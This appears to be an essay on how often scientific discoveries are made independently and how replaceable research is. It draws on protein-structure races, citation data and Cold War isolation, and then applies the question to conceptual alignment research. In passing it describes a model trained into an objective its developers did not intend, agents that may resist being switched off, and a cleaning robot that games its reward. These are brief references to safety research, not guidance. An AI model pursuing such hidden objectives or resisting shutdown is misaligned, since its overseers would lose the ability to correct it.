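They predicted how highly cited each structure's paper would be in its first three years, using only facts a scientist could have known before starting. These included the type of protein, the organism it came from, the gene that codes for it and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared this prediction, which they call the project's potential, with how often teams raced to determine the structure.

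Structures with the lowest potential were in a race less than 6 per cent of the time, and those with the highest potential more than 10 per cent of the time. The probability of being in a race rose by 3.8 percentage points, or more than 60 per cent, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of potential. Potential therefore predicts duplication, but about nine in ten of the most promising structures were still not in a race.

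This probably understates the effect of expected importance. The prediction explained only about 18 per cent of the variation in papers' citation ranks, and scientists surely know things about a protein that the database doesn't record. The comparison also covers a narrow range, from a predicted citation rank of 31 out of 100 for a structure at the 10th percentile of potential to 63 for one at the 90th. It therefore compares fairly unpromising projects with fairly promising ones, and doesn't cover problems that everyone in a field recognises as potential breakthroughs.

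A single visible trait can make almost as much difference. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race than proteins from other organisms, presumably because their structures are more useful in medicine. Difficulty doesn't explain the gap, because human proteins weren't more complex by the available measures.

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which they asked 309 structural biologists to imagine having preliminary results for a project and estimate the chance that another team was working on something very similar. The average estimate was 72 per cent for a project likely to appear in a top journal and 57 per cent for one likely to appear in a medium-impact journal. Structural biologists greatly overestimate their chance of being scooped, so the difference between these estimates is more informative than either number. In a larger survey, with 8,237 responses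 from fields including ecology, optics and social psychology, respondents in every field thought a rival was more likely when a project had higher potential, though the difference was smaller than in structural biology.

Scientists act on these expectations. Public mapping programmes, which aim to cover a wide variety of proteins and publish only about 20 per cent of their structures in journals, took longer over high-potential proteins. Other labs finished theirs faster. Comparing the two groups, Hill and Stein estimate that competition shortened the work on a high-potential structure by more than four months and lowered its quality by 0.4 standard deviations. If important proteins were simply easier to finish or harder to do well, the mapping programmes should have shown the same pattern. (The timing excludes the months spent growing crystals, which the archive doesn't record.)

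A rival team may soon produce its own version of an important structure, but that version may be worse. Later teams made up about three quarters of the lost quality, usually by repeating the experiment from scratch, which typically cost $120,000.

Other evidence that Clancy reviews also suggests that valuable ideas attract more teams. In Hagstrom's survey, scientists with more citations were more likely to have been scooped, even after adjusting for how much they had published. Patent examiners are also more likely to cite valuable patents when rejecting later applications for lack of novelty, although some of those applicants may have copied the idea. Both comparisons measure value in hindsight, so they are weaker evidence than the protein study.

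Clancy concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people can see will be big, and uncommon for the rest. There is good evidence for this difference, but the protein data don't establish that independent discovery is "relatively common" for the promising ideas. He thinks the discoveries least likely to have another team as a backup are the ones "important in retrospect but not in prospect".

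### What paper twins can reveal

*Idea twins* (Bikard, 2020) describes a database of 10,927 pairs of papers that later authors cited side by side. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, the database also grades how alike the papers in each pair are, based on how often authors cite them together, how similar their language is, how many months separate them and whether a journal published them back to back.

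The database can't show which ideas attract several teams, because it includes only ideas that did. As Hill and Stein point out, it misses cases where one team gave up or received nearly all the citations. The loser of a protein race still got an average of 44 per cent of the pair's citations. But when a prestigious lab beat a little-known one, the winner got 65 per cent, so Bikard's method may be worse at finding twins by obscure teams. His pairs also include many papers that journals published back to back, and Hill and Stein removed such cases.

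Twins are more useful for testing the first premise. Bikard says Wu and colleagues' finding on team size could partly reflect the projects that small and large teams choose. If a team of two and a team of twelve publish the same discovery, the idea is nearly the same, so project choice can explain little of any difference between their papers.

*Essays on the Production and Commercialization of New Scientific Knowledge* (Bikard, 2013) uses simultaneous discoveries to compare university and company teams. Its earlier set of 578 such discoveries included 39 made in both a university and a company. The company's version led to more new technology, even though the science was much the same. A similar study of small and large teams would need a measure of disruption that doesn't penalise one paper for citing another on the same discovery.

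### Reasons to expect few rivals

Small teams tend to build on older and less popular work, which could reduce the number of other teams able to make the same discovery. Suppose 40 teams have the skill to make a discovery, but it depends on a paper that only two of them have read. The chance that another team makes it independently is then 10 per cent, compared with 86 per cent if all 40 had read the paper. The drop is smaller if teams can reach the same result by different routes, as Church and Turing did.

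A project should also attract fewer rivals when its value is uncertain. In Hill and Stein's model, scientists put more effort into starting a project when they expect a larger reward. Important projects therefore become crowded only if researchers can predict which ones will be important and agree on them. Structural biologists have something like a list of unsolved proteins, and good clues about which ones others want to solve. Hill and Stein expect this pattern to matter less in fields without such a list, and perhaps when scientists try to open a new line of inquiry.

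Some disruptive papers introduce a question that nobody else was asking, so no other teams are trying to answer it. Many disruptive papers are also recognized slowly, which suggests that other researchers didn't see their value at first and so were probably not trying to write them. But slow recognition is indirect evidence, because a paper can also go unnoticed for years if it appears in an obscure journal or is hard to read.

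### Reasons to expect many

Other disruptive work answers a question that a whole field already has. Experiments in the late 1960s showed that the particles inside a proton behave almost as if they were free, although they are bound so tightly that nobody has ever isolated one. Asymptotic freedom resolved this widely known puzzle in 1973. More than one small team discovered it independently, as with the Higgs mechanism.

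An urgent practical need also attracts several independent teams. INSEAD Knowledge counted more than 150 teams looking for a Covid-19 vaccine in 2020. If each had only a 1 per cent chance of success, there would still have been a 78 per cent chance that a successful team was joined by at least one other.

Independent teams can reach the same idea even when nobody has identified a problem for them to solve. According to INSEAD Knowledge, most simultaneous discoveries have no driver as obvious as a pandemic. Several people arrived at the conservation of energy in the nineteenth century, when scientific advances, a general interest in engines and a fashionable German philosophy of nature all pointed towards it. They had similar ideas to work with and similar reasons to combine them, though none of them was competing to solve a famous puzzle. A project may therefore have rivals even if nobody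 has announced the problem.

Small-team work can also be cheap, so more teams can do it. Only a few laboratories had the equipment to discover the J/ψ meson in 1974, whereas any sufficiently skilled theorist could have worked on the Higgs mechanism with pencil and paper. Obscure sources reduce the number of potential rivals and low costs increase it, so team size alone doesn't indicate how many there are.

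Even a famous problem may have only one solver. Mathematicians had known about the Poincaré conjecture, a question about the shape of three-dimensional spaces, for almost a century when Grigori Perelman posted a proof in 2002 and 2003. Many people had wanted a proof, but each had a tiny chance of finding one. Hill and Stein list the later argument over credit among famous priority disputes, but the rival paper, by Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu, worked through the approach Perelman had already made public, so it wasn't an independent discovery.

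### Visibility predicts rivals better than disruption or team size

In the protein data, Hill and Stein found that projects in a race averaged 7.1 authors, compared with 7.5 for other projects, so smaller teams were slightly more likely to have a rival. But high-potential structures, which attract more races, had about one more author per paper than low-potential ones. These comparisons are rough, the differences are small, and neither is good evidence about teams of one to three. Still, they give some reason to doubt that small size by itself keeps rivals away.

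The disruption index is no better a guide, because it doesn't measure how many people could see the problem. Suppose two papers each receive twice as many citations as their most cited reference, and the same share of later authors cite each paper without its references. Lin and colleagues' shorter formula gives both papers the same disruption index. But if the first paper's most cited reference has 50 citations and the second's has 5,000, far more people probably knew the work the second paper built on and could have tried to improve on it.

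Disruptive papers could still have fewer twins on average if they came mostly from problems that few people had noticed. Suppose 80 per cent of disruptive papers and 50 per cent of other papers came from such problems. If obscure problems produced twins 6 per cent of the time and visible ones 10 per cent, as at the two ends of the protein data, 6.8 per cent of disruptive papers and 8 per cent of other papers would have twins. With rates of 10 and 86 per cent, as in the crowding model, the figures would be 25 and 48 per cent. If disruptive papers came mostly from visible problems instead, they would have more twins on average than other papers.

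Nobody has measured that mix. Most of the breakthroughs in Wuestman and colleagues' typology came from work on a known question, which suggests that important work usually starts from a visible problem. But many of those breakthroughs weren't disruptive, and few people may be working on a known question.

The best-supported predictor of rivals is therefore the number of capable people who could see beforehand that a problem was worth solving and had the means to attempt it. This is a more useful guide than a paper's D score or its number of authors. Disruption and small team size may go along with a lack of rivals in some fields, but neither reliably indicates it.

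## What rare duplication says about replaceability

The third premise is that work others rarely duplicate is less replaceable. Duplication measures how many teams reached a result at about the same time, but replaceability depends on what would have happened over the following years if the first team had never done the work. To infer replaceability from duplication, we need an assumption about how the chance of discovery changes over those years.

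Clancy starts with the simplest assumption, that the chance of someone else publishing a result stays the same every year. Suppose a project takes a year, and the researchers face a 2 to 3 per cent chance that someone else publishes the result first, which is roughly what surveys and protein data suggest. If they drop the project, the chance that nobody has published the result after 20 years is between 0.97²⁰ and 0.98²⁰, or 54 to 67 per cent. If the project takes two years, the same 2 to 3 per cent covers two years, and the chance that nobody has published after 20 years rises to between 74 and 82 per cent.

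### From a yearly rate to an expected delay

A funder also needs to know how long the world would wait. Let *h* be the yearly rate at which others would find the result, and let *T* be the number of years over which the result matters. The chance that nobody has found it after *t* years is exp(−*ht*). Adding up that chance over the whole period gives

Expected delay = (1 − exp(−*hT*)) / *h*

If nobody finds the result within *T* years, the delay counts as *T*. The table uses a period of 20 years.

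| Yearly rate *h* | Chance that nobody has found it after 20 years | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 98% | 19.8 years |
| 0.0125 | 78% | 17.7 years |
| 0.025 | 61% | 15.7 years |
| 0.1 | 14% | 8.6 years |
| 0.5 | Less than 0.01% | 2.0 years |

A lower rate always means a longer delay, so the third premise holds under this assumption. But the size of the effect depends on the starting rate. Halving the rate from 0.5 to 0.25 doubles the expected delay from two years to four. Halving it from 0.025 to 0.0125 adds only about two years to an expected delay of 15.7 years, an increase of 12 per cent. Most research already has so few rivals that having even fewer makes little difference to the delay.

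Rates can also vary widely around the average. Suppose one idea in twenty has a rate of 0.5 and the other nineteen have no rivals. The average is still 0.025, but after 20 years about 95 per cent of abandoned ideas would still be missing, compared with 61 per cent if every idea had the average rate. We therefore can't infer how replaceable a typical paper is from how often a whole class of papers has twins.

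### Rivals who stop when they hear the news

A discovery may have no duplicate because its publication stopped everyone else who was working on it. The historian John Hedley Brooke explains that Merton thought discoveries made only once were "merely forestalled multiples". Merton's evidence was that scientists care so much about priority, which would make little sense if nobody else were close to making the same discovery.

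This is a good objection to counting published twins, but it is weaker against Clancy's calculation, which uses a rate based on rivals who finished before they heard of the discovery and assumes that others would keep finishing at that rate. At a rate of 0.025 a year, an idea with no twin still has a 39 per cent chance of another discoverer within 20 years. A 90 per cent chance would require a rate of about 0.115, more than four times as high.

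The measured rate of duplication is probably too low, because it misses teams that gave up early. According to Kellogg Insight, protein researchers who finished second were nearly 20 per cent less likely to publish in a top journal. Clancy notes that they lose more citations as the gap between the two publications grows, so a team that is years behind has more reason to stop. But researchers' fear of being scooped is poor evidence of how many teams gave up, since structural biologists greatly overestimate that risk.

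Merton also limited his own claim. Historians know who solved a problem, but usually not how many others tried and failed. He warned that if funders cut the number of teams on a problem to avoid duplication, the solution "may become anything but inevitable", at least for a while.

Patents offer another way to look for rivals who drop a project when someone else gets there first, since inventors can't always see what others have applied for. Until 2000, the US patent office kept applications secret until it granted a patent. It then began to publish most of them after 18 months. Clancy describes a study by Lück and colleagues, which found that earlier disclosure reduced later applications that overlapped with pending ones by 5 to 15 per cent. Publication therefore stops some duplication, but most of the overlap in this case had other causes.

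Clancy also estimates that others reinvent at most about 8 per cent of patented inventions over a decade, or 0.8 per cent a year. He starts from the 14 per cent of patents that examiners used to reject a later application for lack of novelty, and assumes that at most 57 per cent of such rejections end the application. He puts little weight on the result because some later applicants may have copied the invention, while other people could have reinvented it but gave up after searching the records.

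### When an idea becomes easier to find

The rate of duplication may also rise as other people fill in the surrounding knowledge. Whitty (2018), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, gives several examples of an "unlocking idea" that brought a result within reach of more than one person. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann laid out a strategy for proving the prime number theorem, which describes how prime numbers thin out as numbers get larger. Two mathematicians completed separate proofs in 1896. Three independent proofs of a theorem in algebra appeared around 2003, and all relied on a 70-page classification from 1987, so someone looking for rivals in 1986 would have found nobody able to finish the proof that way.

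A rising rate can greatly shorten the expected delay. Suppose the rate is 0.025 per year until an unlocking idea appears and 0.5 afterwards. The expected delay within 20 years falls from 15.7 years to 10.4 if the idea appears after ten years, and to just under four years if it appears after two. In both cases the authors would have seen the same lack of rivals while they were working.

The rate can also fall if a field moves on and nobody returns to the question. Whitty suggests that specialised techniques make simultaneous discovery less likely. In 1998 a doctoral student, Tom Fowler, proved a 1977 conjecture about colouring networks. He used a difficult method that only a small, well-coordinated group had mastered, and the full proof exists only in his dissertation. The chance of a simultaneous proof was tiny, but it might have grown if more people had learned the method.

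Nobody knows whether rising or falling rates are more common. When a result depends on an obvious missing piece, assuming a constant rate probably underestimates the chance that others will find that result. The same examples suggest that the missing piece can be especially valuable, because losing it would also delay everything it makes possible.

### Different ideas that do the same job

A result can be unique and still replaceable if another idea would serve the same purpose. It is reasonable to count such substitutes as well as exact duplicates, although Li and colleagues' test for substitutes is too broad.

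Power laws, in which most values are small and a few are enormous, provide an example. Incomes follow this pattern, as does the number of species in a biological genus. Simkin and Roychowdhury's *Re-inventing Willis* compares several explanations for it. In the statistician Udny Yule's model from the 1920s, species and genera multiply at random. In the economist David Champernowne's model, people move between income brackets by chance. Simkin and Roychowdhury find the two models similar but not identical. Someone who only wants to know how chance could produce a power law could use either one, but a biologist studying how genera grow would still need Yule's.

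Substitutes can greatly reduce what the original authors added. Suppose an exact duplicate would arrive at a rate of 0.025 per year, but substitutes that are 80 per cent as good arrive at a rate of 0.2 per year. Ignoring exact duplicates, over a 20-year period the world would wait an average of 4.9 years for a substitute and then lack 20 per cent of the value for the remaining 15.1. The authors' contribution is therefore equivalent to about 7.9 years of the full result, about half the 15.7 years calculated from the duplication rate alone.

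If a paper introduces a new question, nobody else may be trying to answer it, so there may be no substitutes on the way. But counting twin discoveries can't distinguish that paper from one that had plenty of substitutes. The distinction matters most in fields where two papers are rarely similar enough to count as the same discovery.

### Ideas that people lose and find again

Publishing a discovery doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. Merton points out that new ideas often go unnoticed until someone else rediscovers them, and that an idea is more likely to be noticed if several people discover it independently. This matters for disruptive work by small teams, which often gains recognition late.

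Simkin and Roychowdhury describe the repeated discovery of preferential attachment, the idea that things with many connections tend to gain more. Herbert Simon used an equivalent model in 1955 to explain why a few words account for so much of a text. Derek de Solla Price applied it to citations in 1976. Barabási and Albert reinvented it for networks in 1999, in a paper that Li and colleagues use as an example of disruption. A paper can therefore be disruptive in its own field and still duplicate an idea published decades earlier. Simkin and Roychowdhury also count at least six rediscoveries of branching processes, a related mathematical idea from the nineteenth century.

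These cases show that an idea can be rediscovered decades later, but not how often that happens. Simkin and Roychowdhury looked for reinventions, and nobody can make a similar list of forgotten ideas that were never rediscovered.

Late recognition also changes the calculation of delay. Suppose a paper goes unread for 30 years and is then useful for 20. At a rate of 0.025 a year, there is a 53 per cent chance that someone else would have found the result during those first 30 years. If people would have recognised the later version by the same date, the paper's expected contribution is 7.4 years, compared with 15.7 if it had been useful for 20 years from publication.

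Whitty gives an extreme example. In 1979 Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott independently proved a theorem about groups, the structures mathematicians use to study symmetry. Most of it was already in a book that Camille Jordan had published in 1870, but his version did little to help later mathematicians. The mathematician Peter Cameron suggests that they overlooked it because the theorem had little use before the classification of finite simple groups, a huge project that was nearing completion in 1979.

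### What happened when scientists lost contact

The best check on these calculations would be a group of researchers who never heard about other people's discoveries. The First World War came close to creating one when scientists in the Allied countries and the Central Powers lost access to each other's work. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) studied the effects of this loss using records of university scientists, papers from 160 leading journals between 1900 and 1930, Nobel Prize nominations and US patents.

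After 1914, the share of citations going to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85 per cent, relative to citations of research from home. Citations of the enemy's pre-war research didn't fall in this way. The drop therefore seems to have happened because scientists didn't know about the newer work, not because they refused to cite it for political reasons.

The similarity between paper titles from opposing camps fell by half a standard deviation, relative to the similarity between titles from the same country. This suggests that the camps did not quickly repeat each other's discoveries, since doing so should have kept their papers similar. The evidence is only indirect, because titles show what people studied and not what they found.

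Iaria and colleagues also compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad, such as American biochemists, with those who had relied on research from home, such as American biologists. The results imply that the biochemists' output fell by about 30 per cent relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had relied on the other camp's leading work also produced less research worthy of a Nobel nomination.

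Those who had relied on the top 1 per cent of research lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3 or 5 per cent. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that others would soon have replaced the most important work. But the absence of valuable work can cause a large loss even if it lasts only two or three years, so the finding doesn't show that the best research takes longest to replace.

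Soviet and Western mathematicians were separated for much longer. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran describe how the Soviet government restricted contact with the West, to varying degrees, from 1922 to 1992. After a political campaign against the mathematician Nikolai Luzin in 1936, his colleagues published almost exclusively in Russian and in Soviet journals.

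American and Soviet mathematicians ended up with very different specialities. In the 1980s Americans published about three times as many papers overall. In integral equations, though, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers for every American one, while in statistics they published only 0.06. Borjas and Doran attribute much of the difference to a few influential people. Andrey Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold built up areas in which Americans did far less than the size of their community would suggest. In the United States, John Milnor and Raoul Bott built up the study of manifolds, which are curved spaces of any dimension, and Soviet mathematicians never replicated that work.

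Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, told the *New York Times* in 1990 that he had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. A Soviet visitor was able to help because Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems.

Some of these gaps come from a lack of opportunity. Soviet researchers had little computing equipment, and a specialist told Borjas and Doran that statistics was politically dangerous because it involved sensitive data. Their neglect of statistics is therefore weak evidence of how hard its results were to find.

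Whitty lists several results that mathematicians found on both sides of the Iron Curtain. In 1971 Stephen Cook in Toronto proved that a fast method for solving one kind of logical puzzle would also solve a vast range of other problems quickly. Leonid Levin found a roughly equivalent result in Moscow. In 1954 two Americans reported that the largest possible flow through a network equals the capacity of its narrowest bottleneck, and Anton Kotzig independently proved a restricted version in Bratislava two years later. These results were central to their fields, which fits Clancy's view that important ideas have more backups. But Whitty was collecting examples of duplication, so we can't tell from his list how many important results had no counterpart.

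Historians could test the constant-rate calculation's prediction. If mathematicians had produced results evenly over 70 years of complete isolation, a rate of 0.025 implies that 47 per cent of those results would still have no counterpart on the other side at the end. The share should be higher if each community contained only some of the world's potential rivals, and lower if ideas leaked across. Clancy proposes taking the 100 most cited Soviet papers that never reached the West and checking how many had a Western equivalent. This would be far more informative than comparing specialities.

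Both separations make it hard to believe that other researchers quickly replace most discoveries. They are much less useful for testing whether rarely duplicated discoveries take longer to replace, because neither study tracks individual results.

### Hard to replace and worth having

An idea may also go unduplicated because nobody else thought it was worth the effort. Clancy suggests that an important paper might have a 10 per cent chance of being scooped each year, which would leave only a 12 per cent chance that nobody else had found the result after 20 years. If so, a collection of rarely duplicated papers will contain a disproportionate number of minor ones.

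As in the earlier formula, a contribution's impact is roughly its value per year multiplied by how much later someone else would have made it, if the later version would be just as good. At rates of 0.5 and 0.025, the expected delays are 2 years and 15.7 years. The project with more rivals therefore has the greater impact if its result is worth more than about eight times as much per year. Differences that large are plausible, because a few discoveries have a disproportionate effect on their fields.

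Replacing a researcher is also different from replacing a result. Merton thought that without a genius, others would eventually have made the same discoveries, but that it would have taken many scientists to do so. When someone leaves a field, though, another person may take the vacant post and do different work that is also useful.

Borjas and Doran's main result suggests that the supply of posts and journal space can strongly affect how much mathematicians publish. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated after 1992, many to the United States. American mathematicians whose work overlapped most with theirs then published less, and the newcomers' papers roughly made up for the loss. Borjas and Doran found no evidence that total output grew much. Paper counts can't show whether the new work was better, but they suggest that adding or removing one person changes a crowded profession's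 total output by fewer papers than that person publishes.

There is also a limit to how much rarity can add to the value of an ordinary project. Even if a result with a rate of 0.025 lost every potential rival, the expected delay within 20 years would rise only from 15.7 years to 20, or by 27 per cent. Someone choosing between projects that already have few rivals would usually gain more by finding one worth twice as much.

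## Whether conceptual alignment research fits the profile

The fourth premise is that conceptual alignment research is disruptive work by small teams. Author lists show team size, but disruption is harder to check because much of the field's writing is missing from the databases used to calculate disruption scores. The number of capable people who could see a problem beforehand also predicts rivals better than team size or disruption does, so it makes sense to ask directly whether anyone else would have done the work.

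### Small teams in a field of small teams

Three well-known works give an idea of what this research looks like. *Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, tries to specify an agent that lets its operators switch it off, and explains why some simple proposals fail. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors, gives a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. *Embedded Agency* (2018), by Abram Demski and Garrabrant, sets out the problems facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about.

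*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, argues that training can produce a model with its own objective, which may differ from the one its developers intended. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, asks how to get a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer.

Some recent empirical papers have many more authors. *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), about how well people can detect what a model is doing from its reasoning and outputs, has 12. The paper on Petri (2025), a tool for auditing models' behaviour, has eight. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) has 24, although it studies AI agents as researchers rather than alignment itself. Other empirical teams are as small as the conceptual ones. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized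 Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a large set of experiments and has three authors.

| Work | Year | Type | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Corrigibility* | 2015 | Conceptual | 4 |
| *Logical Induction* | 2016 | Conceptual | 5 |
| *Embedded Agency* | 2018 | Conceptual | 2 |
| *Risks from Learned Optimization* | 2019 | Conceptual | 5 |
| *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* | 2021 | Conceptual | 3 |
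| *Monitoring Monitorability* | 2025 | Empirical | 12 |
| Petri | 2025 | Empirical | 8 |
| Chen and colleagues | 2026 | Empirical | 3 |
| Kirgis and colleagues | 2026 | Empirical | 24 |

The five conceptual works average 3.8 authors, compared with 3.55 for AI safety publications in general, according to *Global trends and governance insights in AI safety*. Five famous works aren't a representative sample, and the wider average includes papers on policy and engineering, but these figures give no sign that conceptual teams are unusually small for the field. If small teams did produce work that is harder to replace, that would apply to much of AI safety, including many of its experiments.

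The difference in team size also matters very little for disruption. At the rate Leibel and Bornmann estimated, a paper with 3.8 authors would score less than a tenth of a standard deviation higher than one with twelve.

The five conceptual works have nineteen author credits shared among sixteen people, with Garrabrant appearing three times and Soares twice. A small community is a better reason than a small team to expect few rivals, because it limits how many people can do the work. It also makes duplication a less reliable sign of replaceability, because two people with the same idea are likely to find out early and write one paper together.

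### Founding a topic and displacing one

Conceptual alignment research often first appears on internet forums or as a report on an organisation's website. *Embedded Agency* began as a series of illustrated posts, and Chen and colleagues cite *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* as a technical report with a web address. A database of journal and conference papers may omit such a work or list it without its references, and missing references can inflate the disruption score.

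Even with complete references, leaving out the forums can change a score from negative to positive. Suppose 50 forum posts and 30 conference papers follow a conceptual report. Forum writers know the earlier discussion, so 40 of the posts link to both the report and an older post it built on, five link only to the report and five only to the older post. Of the conference papers, 25 cite only the report and five cite both. D is (30 − 45)/80, or −0.19, if everything is counted, and (25 − 5)/30, or 0.67, if only the conference papers are. The report looks disruptive in the second count because most of the citations to the older post are in the forum posts, which that count leaves out.

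Conceptual work may also have very little to displace. *Corrigibility* named a property that hardly anyone had tried to define formally, so later authors had no standard treatment to stop citing. D is erratic for a work that founds a topic this way. It can be +1 if nobody cites the work's references again, or close to zero if one of them is a popular textbook, even though the work is equally important in both cases and has displaced nothing.

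Even if disruptive work were harder to replace, founding work wouldn't necessarily be. Founding work may have few rivals because nobody else is asking the question yet, but that needs a separate argument, and the studies of disruption can't provide evidence for it. Their evidence on theory seems to count against it, since Li and colleagues describe theories as often novel but rarely disruptive.

Bibliometric studies of AI safety mostly measure things other than disruption. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* found that the average AI safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general, which is evidence of impact rather than disruption. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) studies who writes papers with whom. It avoids citation data on the grounds that they are noisy and an imperfect sign of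 how people receive an idea.

Researchers can also leave out conceptual work when they decide what counts as alignment research. The sampling plan in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) covers at least 30 papers from four areas, none of them conceptual: training on human feedback, safety testing, robustness, and interpretability (the study of models' internal workings).

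To measure properly how disruptive conceptual alignment research is, someone would have to build a citation network by hand from posts, reports and papers, or ask researchers which earlier idea each concept replaced. Until someone does that, calling the field disruptive is a guess. Small teams do produce this research, but that is equally true of neighbouring fields.

### Reasons to think few others would have done it

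Companies have little incentive to pay for conceptual alignment research, which is one reason to think it would otherwise go undone. A company that stops its chatbot from insulting customers keeps much of the benefit. But a theory of how to correct a system far more capable than its operators would help every developer, though perhaps not for years. If conceptual research would otherwise go undone, doing it adds to the total amount of safety work, whereas some empirical research only replaces what companies would have done themselves.

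This is a good argument about companies, but universities employ many people to study mathematics and philosophy with no commercial use. Philosophers and logicians were interested in probabilities for unproved statements long before anyone connected the topic with AI safety. They might eventually have found something like logical induction, though perhaps without applying it to AI.

Some people in the field also argue that leading alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that talented newcomers tend to start new lines of research instead of speeding up old ones. Yudkowsky's and Christiano's programmes, for instance, have contributed little to each other. The proposed explanation is that there are many possible approaches, and to choose between them each researcher needs an intuition that few other people share. If so, nobody is likely to finish a programme that its founder abandons.

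That impression may partly come from who gets noticed. People become known as leading researchers by having a programme of their own, while those who join an existing one attract less attention. More importantly, two programmes can be completely different and still be substitutes. Suppose ten programmes each have an independent 10 per cent chance of solving the problem. The chance that at least one succeeds is 65 per cent, or 61 per cent with one programme removed. Losing a programme therefore lowers the chance by about four percentage points, compared with ten if it had been the only one.

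Researchers' disagreement about what is worth doing is better evidence of a lack of rivals. As Hill and Stein's model implies, a project becomes crowded only if many people can tell it is promising. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by an AI model. When the researchers worked alone, their preferences between proposals matched one another's only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement reached 68 per cent for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussing them with a colleague.

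People who disagree this much are unlikely to choose the same project without talking to each other first. But all the proposals were empirical and came from one model, so they may have differed less in quality than real proposals do. Disagreement also makes it harder to know whether a neglected project is worth doing.

### Reasons to think others would have

Many academics who don't call themselves alignment researchers study closely related topics, such as making AI systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions or inferring what people want from how they behave. If 90,000 academics work on AI, 1 per cent of their effort is relevant to alignment, and that effort is a fifth as useful as dedicated research, they contribute the equivalent of 180 full-time alignment researchers.

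Those numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the overlap. Sceptics of the academic contribution think the central problems need people who are deliberately trying to solve them, which would put the overlap for conceptual work close to zero. Others expect progress on fundamental questions to come by accident, from people who have some relevant knowledge and are free to follow their interests. A history of where the field's useful concepts came from would help settle this.

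Some problems also become obvious once people build systems that have them. An engineer who rewards a cleaning robot for removing dust may find that it throws out dusty valuables or rips open cushions to get at the dust inside. The engineer then has to work out how to specify what people want, even without having read any alignment research. But this applies mainly to failures that appear early and do limited damage. If a failure appears only in very capable systems, engineers may discover it too late.

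Some of the field's ideas are also much older than the field. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* that if people can't effectively interrupt a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. He stated the basic problem of alignment and connected it to the operators' ability to intervene, the subject of *Corrigibility*.

Wiener's warning is good evidence that the central worry didn't depend on any one modern author. It is weaker evidence that the technical work was replaceable, because 55 years passed between his article and *Corrigibility*. But the gap doesn't prove that the work was irreplaceable, since for most of those years AI systems were too weak for many people to have a reason to work on the problem.

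### Doing the same thing sooner

A dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) raises the question of whether replaceable work matters. RLHF trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Some alignment researchers worked on it as a safety technique, and companies now use it to make their products more useful. A critic argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the alignment researchers' work on it made no difference.

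The reply was that the main effect of most work in science and engineering is to make something happen sooner. By the critic's reasoning, scaling up language models would also have made no difference to progress in AI, because somebody else would have done it. This reply is right and fits the earlier formula for a contribution's impact, but it also applies to harms. If RLHF also made powerful AI arrive sooner, that has to be weighed against the benefit to safety.

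Speed matters even more when a result is useful only before a certain date. Suppose developers need a safety method before they deploy a particular system, and others would find it at a rate of 0.5 a year. The chance that nobody else finds the method in time is 8 per cent if deployment is five years away, but 37 per cent if it is two years away. A contribution can therefore still be decisive when many others are working on the same problem, if the deadline is close.

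### Early framing and current research

The field has grown a lot since the first of the five conceptual works appeared. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found a significant increase in research from 2015, and *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reports growth since 2016. *Global trends and governance insights in AI safety* reports that 82 per cent of publications appeared in the last five years of a period ending in June 2025. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* includes 4,564 people with more than one paper in AI safety or ethics. Only a fraction of them could do conceptual alignment research, but there were far fewer people to choose from in 2015.

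Recent conceptual work suggests what a more crowded field looks like. Joe Carlsmith argued in a 2025 essay that empirical alignment research is easier to evaluate than conceptual research, and therefore easier to hand over to AI. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguished "crisp" tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from "fuzzy" ones, which don't. It warned that people's judgement is systematically flawed on some fuzzy tasks, so AI systems trained on that judgement would make errors that nobody catches. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) then presented benchmarks for questions that researchers have to settle mostly by argument.

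These aren't independent discoveries, since Bowkis and colleagues took the distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks from Jan Leike and acknowledge Carlsmith's influence on the plan they criticise. But several groups were working on closely related ideas within about a year and a half. If one of them had worked on something else, readers would probably soon have had a reasonable substitute.

Early work can be much harder to replace than current work. In a hypothetical case, others would have defined a concept at a rate of 0.025 a year from 2015, rising to 0.5 a year in 2023 because new AI systems had made the problem obvious. Without the people who first defined it in 2015, the expected delay over the following 20 years is 8.9 years. For someone who first defines a similar concept in 2023, the expected delay is only two years.

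The early authors deserve credit for all 8.9 years only if people could use the concept from the start. If it had no use before 2023, only the delay after that date matters. There is an 82 per cent chance that nobody else would have found the concept by then, in which case the expected wait would be two more years, so the early authors' contribution is worth about 1.6 years. That is slightly less than the contribution of someone who starts in 2023.

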